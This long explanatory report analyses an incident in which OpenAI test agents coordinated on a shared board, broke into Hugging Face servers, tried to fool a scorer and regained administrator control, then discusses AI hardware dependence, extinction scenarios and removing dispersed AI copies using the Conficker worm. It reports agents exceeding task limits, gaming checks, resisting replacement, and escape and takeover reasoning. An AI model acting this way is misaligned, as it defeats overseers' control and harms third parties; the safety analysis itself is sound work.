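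The agents divided the work. About ten hours after the board started, its founder came across a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder compressed its notes, posted them and let the newer agent take over the research. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents tried to build easier versions of the target programs, while others tried to alter transcripts or find out how the scoring worked. Agents also passed on parts of their assignments. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newer agent.

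The agents set up rules as they went along. Shared resources had owners, and any agent could call for a hold or veto a plan. Agents opened personal mailboxes when the main list grew too long. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 started using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none answered.

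In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom predicted that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. The incident partly supports this. METR didn't notice any agents living off the others' work without contributing, which is a constant problem among people, and most agents shared what they found even when it didn't help with their own task. But they duplicated work, misunderstood each other and overwrote each other's changes. METR thinks the group did some things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done even with much more time, but it couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

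Agents can set up a board wherever they can all read and write. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to work on tasks together. They also made an account whose name looked like the administrator's by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

Closing one channel may only briefly stop agents from communicating. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and two days later the agents had a new one on the same service. The research model had been in training while the first board existed and may have learned to use such boards then. If so, the habit was in its weights, and deleting messages couldn't remove it.

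### Why one instance is expendable

Agents had to end their own runs to get some of the information on the board. The scoring program started only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the run, so an agent working alone could never use anything it learned about the scorer in operation. With the board, an agent could arrange for a message to be sent after its run ended. On 11 July, one such message revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which later agents used to improve their own experiments.

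Other agents tried to crash their own target programs to see whether an easier version would replace the original. If it didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent with a large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment. In its written reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it acts, it finally concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

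A simple comparison explains the logic. Suppose an instance has a chance *q* of passing its own task. By giving up, it can provide information that raises the chance of each of *N* other instances by *d*. The group as a whole gains if

*N* × *d* > *q*.

If an instance raises the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 other instances, the group gains 0.3 expected passes. The group therefore benefits even if the instance gives up its own chance of passing, as long as that chance was below 30%. Many agents estimated their own chance as close to zero because they had already seen their flag in a way they expected the scorer to penalize.

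Stopping is a much smaller sacrifice for an instance than dying is for a person, because the instance loses only its working memory, and the board kept the useful part of that for the other instances.

The agents didn't always put the group first, though. The agent that had the idea of sending messages after submission removed its own set-up shortly before it submitted, because it estimated a risk of perhaps more than 20% for a benefit of less than 5%. Another promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. The others may not have acted out of altruism either, since OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and METR notes that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

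Stopping individual agents does little to contain such a group while other agents can still read their notes. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. When OpenAI cleaned up the next day, it also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

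### Reading 70,000 messages

If a person needs one minute to read and understand each message, then reading everything on the board takes

70,000 × 1 minute ≈ 1,170 hours,

or about seven months of full-time work. The agents wrote almost ten messages a minute on average, so keeping up with them would have required ten readers at every hour of the day and night, or about 40 people working normal weeks. One minute per message is also optimistic. Many messages were long strings of abbreviations, which METR found hard to interpret without a lot of context.

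METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged only one million tokens each, they would contain nearly a billion words in total. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

METR's investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, these agents could in principle have read 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. Getting a reliable account from them was much harder. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings, and the investigators could check only part of their work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it made a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences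 between two datasets. A third did not make clear that an agent in the attack had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one.

The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case in which they lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. It found that they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Copies of one model had missed each other's mistakes in the Bun port, and in this case copies may also have made each other's misconduct look better than it was.

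People also read code more slowly than agents write it. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful work, would need more than 1,300 hours to read the 535,496 lines that Bun's instances translated in 11 days.

But the volume of messages doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to react. The company's responders had found the first message board on 27 June, and they could tell that it didn't belong in a test of isolated agents without reading 70,000 messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the board or how significant the communication was. A rule to stop the test after any contact between isolated agents would have required very little reading to apply. The 1,170 hours matter mostly for finding out afterwards what happened.

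### Clock rate is not speed of thought

Bostrom's figures suggest that AI systems could be far faster than people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz microprocessor runs two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a chip would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

Actual AI systems are much slower than this, because clock rate only measures how often a component can take one small step, not how many steps a thought requires or how many components work at once. Bostrom pointed out that the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using a huge number of them in parallel, and that anything it does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential steps. A language model needs far more sequential steps. If a 2 GHz chip produces 100 tokens per second, 20 million clock cycles pass for each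 token.

Much of that time goes into moving data. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's active weights from memory. A chip that reads 3 terabytes per second can fetch 100 GB of weights 30 times a second, so at one token per fetch it writes at most 30 tokens per second, however fast its clock runs. Splitting the weights over several chips raises this limit. The chip can also use each fetch to serve many instances at once, but this doesn't speed up any single text.

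The Bun port allows a more useful comparison. The table assumes that people read about 250 words a minute and speak about 150.

| Comparison | People | AI system | Advantage of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of basic components | 200 Hz | 2 GHz | 10,000,000 times |
| Reading | 5.6 tokens per second | 97 tokens per second | 17 times |
| Writing (speaking, for people) | 3.3 tokens per second | 11 tokens per second | 3 times |
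| Calendar time for the port | 1 year for three engineers | 11 days for 64 copies | 33 times |
| Working hours for the port | 6,000 | 17,000 | None; people needed about a third of the hours |

The AI system's token rates are averages that include time spent waiting for tests, so an instance is faster than this while it is writing. Even so, a ten-million-fold advantage in clock cycles shrinks to between three- and seventeen-fold when we compare text, and it disappears when we compare finished work per hour. Sumner estimated the human figures for the port. On poor hardware, even the advantage in writing speed disappears. The 15 TV boxes produced text more slowly than a person talks.

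The message board had so many entries mostly because there were so many agents. About 63,000 of the entries were text messages, or roughly 50 for each of the 1,200 agents, which a talkative person could easily write in a few days. But a group of people couldn't have changed direction as quickly as the agents did. When one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in within hours, without anyone having to call them in or brief them.

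The agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers a little over 11 hours after reading those first files. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until nine days after it began. For containment, the gap between how fast the agents moved and how long OpenAI took to identify them matters more than any comparison between neurons and chips.

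### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the incident to distinguish events that people tend to confuse. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, as criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment that is meant to contain the AI. OpenAI's agents did both. Full escape, in which an AI keeps running beyond its developer's reach, and infiltration, in which an AI acts as an insider, remain hypothetical.

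The agents ran on OpenAI's machines but reached Hugging Face's servers. They also took over an outside machine and used it to relay commands. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and the attack had already faded when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

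OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time. It ended the ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the research model and its close relatives and locked away their weights, except for one little-used version that it found six days later. This wasn't a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control.

An off switch is only useful if somebody knows when to use it and the agents don't control it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of the cloud system behind OpenAI's research environment, which brought them closer to controlling the machines they depended on. To escape fully, they would also have needed somewhere else to run, with either their own weights or access to another model.

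### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many headlines said the agents had gone "rogue". Techdirt objects that the word treats software like a person and hides more important issues. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. *The 'War Games' Problem*, by a scholar of technology law and ethics in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that "rogue" also makes it look as if the companies could have done little. It adds that developers who don't specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it tries every possible way to reach its goal.

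The criticism of the companies is well founded, at least for OpenAI, which switched off safeguards, let the test continue after the first alert and resumed it within days of the second. But the agents had been told to use only the intended flaw, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. METR found that such doubts very rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another asked the board for consent before emailing a researcher.

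The agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face had little to do with rebellion. Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors, was one of METR's investigators. According to Techdirt, she had expected to find that the agents attacked to steal the answers to their tasks, but they already knew how to calculate the answers.

METR had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so seemed mainly to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Helping other agents came up in 21 cases. The classifications suggest that most of the agents broke into another company's servers to learn how to pass a check that OpenAI had never installed. However, METR didn't have time to verify the classifications in detail, and a model's written reasoning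 doesn't always reveal what determines its actions.

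## What AI hardware needs to keep running

Meta's training run for its open-weight model Llama 3 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The run used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

AI systems don't need food or sleep, but large ones need a lot of other upkeep, which people provide. An AI system whose goals require it to keep running therefore has a reason not to destroy the people who maintain it.

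### What broke

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty processor | 148 | 35.3% |
| Processor's main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other processor faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

Meta reported that faulty processors caused 30.1% of the interruptions, but 148 of the 419 interruptions is 35.3%. The count of 148 is probably right, because Meta's counts add up to 419 while its percentages add up to only 95%. If so, processor faults of all kinds caused 64% of the interruptions, rather than the 58.7% Meta reported.

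The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and it needed significant manual intervention only three times. Software handled the other failures. Such software can take a faulty machine out of service and restart the job on a spare, but a technician has to replace the broken part.

Individual processors are quite reliable. The interruptions are frequent because there are so many processors:

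average time between interruptions = average time per processor ÷ number of processors.

Meta's figures imply one interruption per processor every 5.8 years, or one every 3.1 hours across 16,384 processors. At the same rate, a single processor has an 84% chance of running for a year without interruption.

### Why training is more fragile than inference

In a large training run, thousands of processors work on the same update to the weights. They combine their results after every step, and none can start the next step until all have finished, so one slow processor delays all the others. If a processor fails, the job usually stops, goes back to its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and repeats the lost work.

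Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so a hardware failure destroys only working memory, and other copies of the model can carry on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ReviveMoE* how Huawei recovers from a failure by leaving out the broken processor and moving its users' requests to healthy ones. On a system of 80 processors, this took about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. They also found that DeepSeek V3 lost little accuracy when one in 32 of its "experts", specialised parts that it uses selectively, was missing.

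A very large model is still vulnerable to hardware failure because a single copy may need many processors. Li and colleagues note that one failure can halt an entire deployment, and that DeepSeek V3 needed at least 320 processors for one stage of inference. A small model that fits on one processor avoids this problem.

An AI system can also keep running without further training. Frequent training failures would slow its improvement but wouldn't shut down the copies already running.

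### Failure rates in 2025 and 2026

Later figures are similar to Meta's. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in a South Korean training project that used 504 newer Nvidia processors. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a later Meta run. The table assumes eight processors in each of those servers.

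| Cluster | Processors | Time between interruptions | Time per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| Lablup | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.5 years |
| Meta, later run | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |

Meta's later run was more reliable per processor than Llama 3's, partly because its engineers had fixed known faults and quickly removed bad processors. Faulty processors caused only 7% of the interruptions, and memory became the most common cause.

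The figure of 18 minutes is harder to explain. At the later run's rate, 100,000 processors would have one failure every 50 minutes, so Salpekar and colleagues' figure implies that each processor causes failures almost three times as often. Restarting a job of that size takes about ten minutes, so a failure every 18 minutes leaves only 44% of the time for training, compared with 80% if failures came every 50 minutes. Meta's new method also reaches 80%, by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model and restarting only the group with the fault.

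Failure counts from different companies are hard to compare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 processors at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, or about one every three and a half minutes. Yet ByteDance reported 97% effective training time, so most failures can't have stopped the whole cluster for long.

In silent data corruption, a processor produces wrong numbers without any warning and keeps running. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent corruption, to seven machines, and engineers took between several hours and several days to find the cause. An AI system that maintained its own hardware would have to find such faults, possibly while running on the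 faulty machine.

Operators keep spares in case hardware fails. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 machines, with four more in reserve, that had hardware problems almost every week. When the reserve runs out, somebody has to repair the broken machines. *SIGMA* (2025) covers a cluster of about 2,000 new processors whose longest run without a failure rose from 24 to 80 hours between March and July 2025. Automation handled most of the recovery, but repair times still depended mainly on an outside servicing company's schedule.

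### What a data centre consumes

| Need | Who supplies it | How long a data centre can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-plant and grid workers, fuel suppliers | Hours to days, using backup generators |
| Cooling | Technicians, water companies, makers of pumps and chillers | Minutes at full load |
| Repairs and spare parts | Technicians, manufacturers, delivery companies | Weeks to years, with fewer and fewer working machines |
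| New processors | A chip industry spread over many countries | Several years |

These times are rough and vary with the site and its stocks. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 2–5% of machines have a hardware failure each month. If nobody repaired the machines and every failure were permanent, 78% would still work after a year at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one. The real decline would probably be slower at first, because a restart fixes many failures.

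Processors are the hardest item to replace. Designers in the United States depend on factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines to print the circuits and need memory chips from South Korea. AI Impacts estimates that an AI processor lasts about five to seven years and points out that much of the knowledge needed to make one is in engineers' heads. Other organisations have found this knowledge difficult to copy.

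### A brain's 20 watts

A human brain uses about 20 watts. An H100 processor uses up to 700 watts, and newer processors use 1,000 or more. The 16,384 H100s in the Llama 3 training run could together draw 11.5 megawatts, as much as about 570,000 brains, not counting cooling and other equipment.

One processor can run many copies of a model, though, so power per copy is a fairer comparison. By the earlier estimate, a copy of a model with a trillion active parameters needs two chips, which use 1,400 watts at 700 watts per chip. A copy of a model with 100 billion needs a fifth of a chip, or 140 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts, so a copy of the smaller model uses only about 1.4 times as much power as a person.

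Electricity is also cheap compared with food. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a copy of the smaller model costs about 34 cents a day to power, and a copy of the larger one about $3.40. But a person can eat many different things and can find or grow some of them, while a processor depends on people to generate a steady supply of electricity.

Meta reports that when all the processors in a large training run pause or start at once, the power they draw can change instantly by tens of megawatts, which stretches the limits of the grid. Midday heat also caused Llama 3's training speed to vary by 1–2% over the day.

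### How far "low survival needs" is true

AI systems don't need food, sleep, air or pay. The claim that they need little to survive is most convincing for stored weights, since people can't be put in storage. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3 405B takes up 810 GB, which fits on a single disk that can be left unplugged. Disks deteriorate, so somebody should copy the file to a new one every few years.

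A large AI system, however, needs electricity every second it runs and repairs every week. A brain usually outlasts a processor by many decades, so Bostrom's contrast between brains that decay over decades and microprocessors that don't is misleading for AI hardware. A model outlasts its processor only because people can move its weights to a new machine.

### Why an AI might need people alive

AI Impacts argues that killing all humans would be "suicide" for an AI that depends on people to keep its hardware running. If everyone suddenly died, power plants would stop, parts would break and nobody would make new processors. The argument applies to an AI with long-term goals, which has to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

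A simple comparison shows when the argument works. Let *w* be the chance that the AI keeps running if it leaves people alive, and *s* the chance that it can keep itself running without them. If survival is what matters to it, killing everyone makes sense only when

*s* > *w*.

For a large system today, *s* is close to zero. Robots would raise it, which would weaken the protection. The protection also weakens if *w* falls, because an AI that expects people to delete it next week has little to lose. Threatening to shut down an AI could therefore make its dependence on people less of a restraint.

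The argument also applies only to killing everyone, or enough people to bring down the economy. An AI could instead seize power and keep the workers it needs. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says AI systems could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

### RAND's four requirements for extinction

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, lists four things an AI would need in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*:

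- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The fourth is needed because it is so hard to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to keep acting against isolated survivors after society had collapsed. But the researchers, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, say the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

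The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule out extinction from engineered diseases. They thought deliberately heating the planet with very strong greenhouse gases was a true extinction threat, though they were unsure how AI would play a key role in it. The fourth requirement, surviving without maintainers, seems weakest in this case because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and could go on killing after the AI had stopped. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for this scenario, and surviving without maintainers isn't among them.

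RAND's requirement is therefore a good reason to doubt that a present-day AI could kill everyone who survived a collapse. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could cause the collapse, because that would take only enough working machines to start it.

### When robots could do the maintenance

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power plants, mine raw materials, and build new processors and more robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

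Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that these aren't very useful yet. Cotra believes the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving. Lee puts more emphasis on the robots' bodies. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors and heal when cut, and nobody has built a cheap, durable robot with most human abilities. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

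Suppose good robots existed and manufacturers made 10,000 in the first year, then doubled production every year. Production would pass ten million a year after ten years, which fits Cotra's forecast if the doubling starts soon. Breakdowns could prevent this growth, though. If ten million robots each broke down once a week, they would need about 1.4 million repairs a day, mostly by other robots that broke down just as often.

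They also disagree about how much of an obstacle workers' practical knowledge would be. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, because so much depends on people who know what settings a particular machine needs. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, since chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. She also expects future systems to be better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error.

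Lee's doubts fit the present evidence better. His best example is the delivery robot company Starship, whose robots seemed about to become common six years ago but still aren't. But food delivery to students is a weak guide to an industry with as much money as AI, especially if AI speeds up the engineering. Cotra and Lee would both watch the quality and number of humanoid robots over the next few years, and Lee would look especially at their cost and ease of repair.

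AI Impacts hopes people would notice an AI practising for self-sufficiency, because running a chip factory is much harder to hide than a dishonest answer. People would probably notice, but they might not be alarmed, because a data centre maintained by robots would be a commercial success that its owners had built on purpose. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly assumes in its scenario that an AI first gains power in one country with human co-operation and then has the robots built there.

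### Paying, deceiving or directing people

An AI doesn't need robots if people keep its hardware running. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, though nobody has mapped the whole supply chain. AI Impacts considers it much harder to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills than to control a small, selected group.

An AI wouldn't have to persuade most of the people who keep its hardware running. A power-plant worker in Texas already supplies electricity to data centres without knowing what runs there, and a mine in Chile sells its copper to whoever pays. As long as the economy works, the AI can buy what it needs, and it has to deceive only the people who might otherwise switch it off. Its dependence on people is therefore a poor guarantee that they will control it. It would still have a reason to keep them alive, since it needs their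 economy to continue.

The fewer workers an AI needs, the more realistic it becomes for the AI to control them directly. Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do, which means they wouldn't need to be experts. Lee agrees that this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people an AI would need, because once it needs only hundreds or thousands, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough.

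### Running on machines that already exist

A smaller AI system might keep running for years without replacement hardware. Suppose a thousand processors each run one copy of a model. If every processor fault in the Llama 3 run had been permanent, a processor would have lasted about nine years on average. At that rate, roughly 570 of the thousand would still work after five years. This estimate is rough because the Llama 3 run lasted only 54 days and older processors may fail more often. There appears to be no published test of an AI system running for years without human maintenance.

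While people are alive, the grid powers AI hardware unless they deliberately cut the power. Without people, only machines with their own supply, such as solar panels and batteries, would keep running for long. Very modest hardware might be enough, such as Anthropic's slow group of TV boxes. But the boxes couldn't make replacement processors, so an AI that survived on them would need robots to do that before the last box wore out.

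## Finding and removing every copy: the Conficker worm and plans for a dispersed AI

The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. It had no AI, copied itself by fixed methods and relied on its makers for new orders. Six years after defenders had cut it off from its makers, it still infected nearly a million computers, and nobody ever removed all of it. It did much less damage than security experts had feared.

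### How Conficker's makers lost control of it

Conficker exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. The worm also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, so automatic repairs could not reach infected machines.

The makers sent their orders through websites. Every day, the infected machines calculated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. The makers needed to register only one, while defenders had to block all 250. But every copy of the worm contained the method for calculating the list, so once researchers had worked it out, they could calculate future addresses too.

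In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses the worm would try to contact before it could use them. The group pointed addresses it had registered to its own servers, called sinkholes, which recorded every machine that tried to make contact.

The group made small mistakes twice in March, and the worm's makers used them to install a new version on some of the machines. This version calculated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250 and let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. In April, the makers used this version to sell fake antivirus software for $50–100, and nearly a million people bought it.

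Conficker caused harm, but it could have caused far more, according to SecurityWeek's *Two Years After the Conficker Worm, Are We Still At Risk?* (2011). It had infected millions of machines that its makers could have used to attack websites or spread other malware, but the Conficker Working Group kept most of them out of the makers' reach. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group considered this its biggest success, and its inability to clean the infected computers its biggest failure.

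### Six years of cleaning up

In spring 2010, Conficker was still on well over 6 million machines, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* (2010). Asghari and colleagues found that infections peaked in most countries around the end of that year. They probably peaked because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines, and the defenders don't seem to have caused it.

After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant percentage:

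machines after *t* weeks = machines at the peak × e^(−*γt*).

In the median country, the decay rate *γ* was 0.009 per week, which means the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, the number halves every 77 weeks and would take about 30 years to fall from a million machines to one.

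Several countries had set up national centres that worked through internet providers to tell people their computers were infected. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. That was short-sighted, since an infected machine was also open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses in the logs of GameOver Zeus, a newer, more serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs.

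Clean-up seemed to proceed more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, so much of the decline in infections may have come from people buying new computers rather than removing the worm. After twelve years, the antivirus company Bitdefender was still recording up to 150,000 Conficker detections a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*, though one machine can cause many detections.

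### The chance of finding every copy

Suppose defenders search for *n* copies of a program and find each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they find all of them is

*p*ⁿ.

If the defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy and there are 100 copies, the chance of finding them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, one copy survives. With 10,000 copies, about 100 survive and the chance of finding them all is practically zero. To have an even chance of finding all 10,000, the defenders would need a 99.993% chance of finding each one.

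If a second search is independent of the first, each copy escapes both only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of clearing all 100 copies rises to 99%. But in practice, a copy that survives one search often survives the next for the same reason, for example because its owner never updates the machine.

The calculation changes in the defenders' favour if the copies share a flaw. Let *s* be the probability that defenders discover a flaw that exposes every copy at once. If they don't discover one, they have to search for each copy separately, so the chance of finding them all becomes

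*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ.

If *s* is 50%, the defenders have at least an even chance however many copies there are. Conficker's method for calculating addresses was a flaw of this kind, since it led most infected machines to contact the sinkholes. But seeing a machine in the logs didn't let anyone repair it. The formula therefore gives the chance of removing every copy only if defenders can also access every machine they find.

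Copies of an AI model probably share such flaws too, because they have the same weights. But they also share strengths, so a way of hiding that works against one set of defenders may work against all of them.

### How fast defenders have to work

Copies that survive a search can make more copies. If a population doubles every *T* days when nobody interferes, it grows at a rate of ln 2 / *T* per day. If defenders remove copies at a rate of *r* per day, the population shrinks only when

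*r* > ln 2 / *T*.

So the average copy must last less than about 1.44 doubling times (*T* / ln 2). On Anthropic's TV boxes, where Gemma would take three to six days to double, defenders would have to remove the average copy within 4.3 to 8.7 days. In Palisade's simulated outbreak, they would have about 76 minutes.

If defenders took ten days on average to remove a copy, about as long as companies typically take to detect an intrusion, even the slow TV-box population would grow. Conficker's clean-up was much slower, and the average infected machine stayed infected for about two years after the peak. Removal at that rate would shrink a population only if it took more than 77 weeks to double.

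Growth also slows as free machines run out. If there is room for *K* copies in total and a copy can return to a machine after somebody cleans it, a standard model of this process settles at

*K* × (1 − *rT* / ln 2).

A botnet the size of Kimwolf has room for about 133,000 instances of Gemma (*K*). If the population doubles every three days at first and the average copy lasts ten days, it settles at about 75,000 instances. If defenders cut the average to five days, it settles at about 18,000, and at four days the population dies out. Faster removal therefore helps most near the threshold at which the population dies out. Defenders can also reduce *K* by fixing vulnerable devices before an AI reaches them.

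These formulas optimistically treat all machines alike. Owners who monitor their machines would remove copies within hours, but a copy on a TV box that nobody updates might last until somebody throws the box away. As with Conficker, the last copies would be on the machines that people maintain least.

### What "switched off" means when there are backups

Anyone who has a model's weights can start it again after every running instance has been shut down, so destroying the model would require deleting every copy of the weights. A copy on an unplugged disk is much harder to find than a running program because it sends no traffic and uses no power.

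A stored file can't run, though, until a person or another program loads it onto a suitable machine. A hidden backup is therefore most dangerous when one of the AI's instances is still running somewhere, or when somebody wants to restore the system. Somebody will nearly always want to restore an open-weight model.

Finding every copy can be difficult even on a company's own systems. OpenAI, for example, at first overlooked one version of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

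AI companies also keep backups on purpose. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

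Storing a model's weights costs little, much less than keeping the model available to the public. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number it serves. When it retires a model, it therefore stops running it for customers but keeps the weights. The company hopes to make past models available again one day.

Anthropic's promise to store its models' weights is partly a safety measure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to avoid replacement. If a model sees having its weights stored as a form of survival, the promise gives it less reason to resist. But the promise works only if the model believes it and cares more about its weights than about running. A model that wants to finish a particular task loses just as much by being stored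 as by being deleted.

Backups also help the people in charge. If an update makes a model behave badly, its developer can return to the previous version. Investigators can run a stored model in a closed environment, recreate the situation in which it caused harm, and test whether a proposed fix works. If the developer had deleted the model, investigators would have only its transcripts to study.

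The same applies to computers that an AI has broken into. Their owners can restore them from a backup made before the break-in, but a later one might bring the AI back.

### What changes when the worm can think

Blocking Conficker's addresses worked because the infected machines couldn't do anything new without orders. Chapman (2011), in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*, compared the operation to cutting off the worm's head. Every copy of a self-sufficient AI agent, by contrast, could carry on with its last instructions and work out for itself what to do next, even if defenders cut it off from whoever released it.

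A dispersed AI could also adapt. Conficker's makers responded to the blocking with a better version, but they needed a mistake by the defenders to deliver it. An AI could use the machines it already controlled to change how its copies communicate, and it could vary its attacks, as the Toronto worm does. If each copy changed in its own way, the copies might no longer share a flaw that defenders could find, but they would also have more trouble recognising and helping each other.

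An AI needs far more computing power than a worm. Conficker could stay on a home computer for years because the machine still worked well enough. A language model fills gigabytes of memory and keeps the processor busy whenever it generates text, so the owner is more likely to notice a problem. Fewer machines can run it, so defenders also know where to look first.

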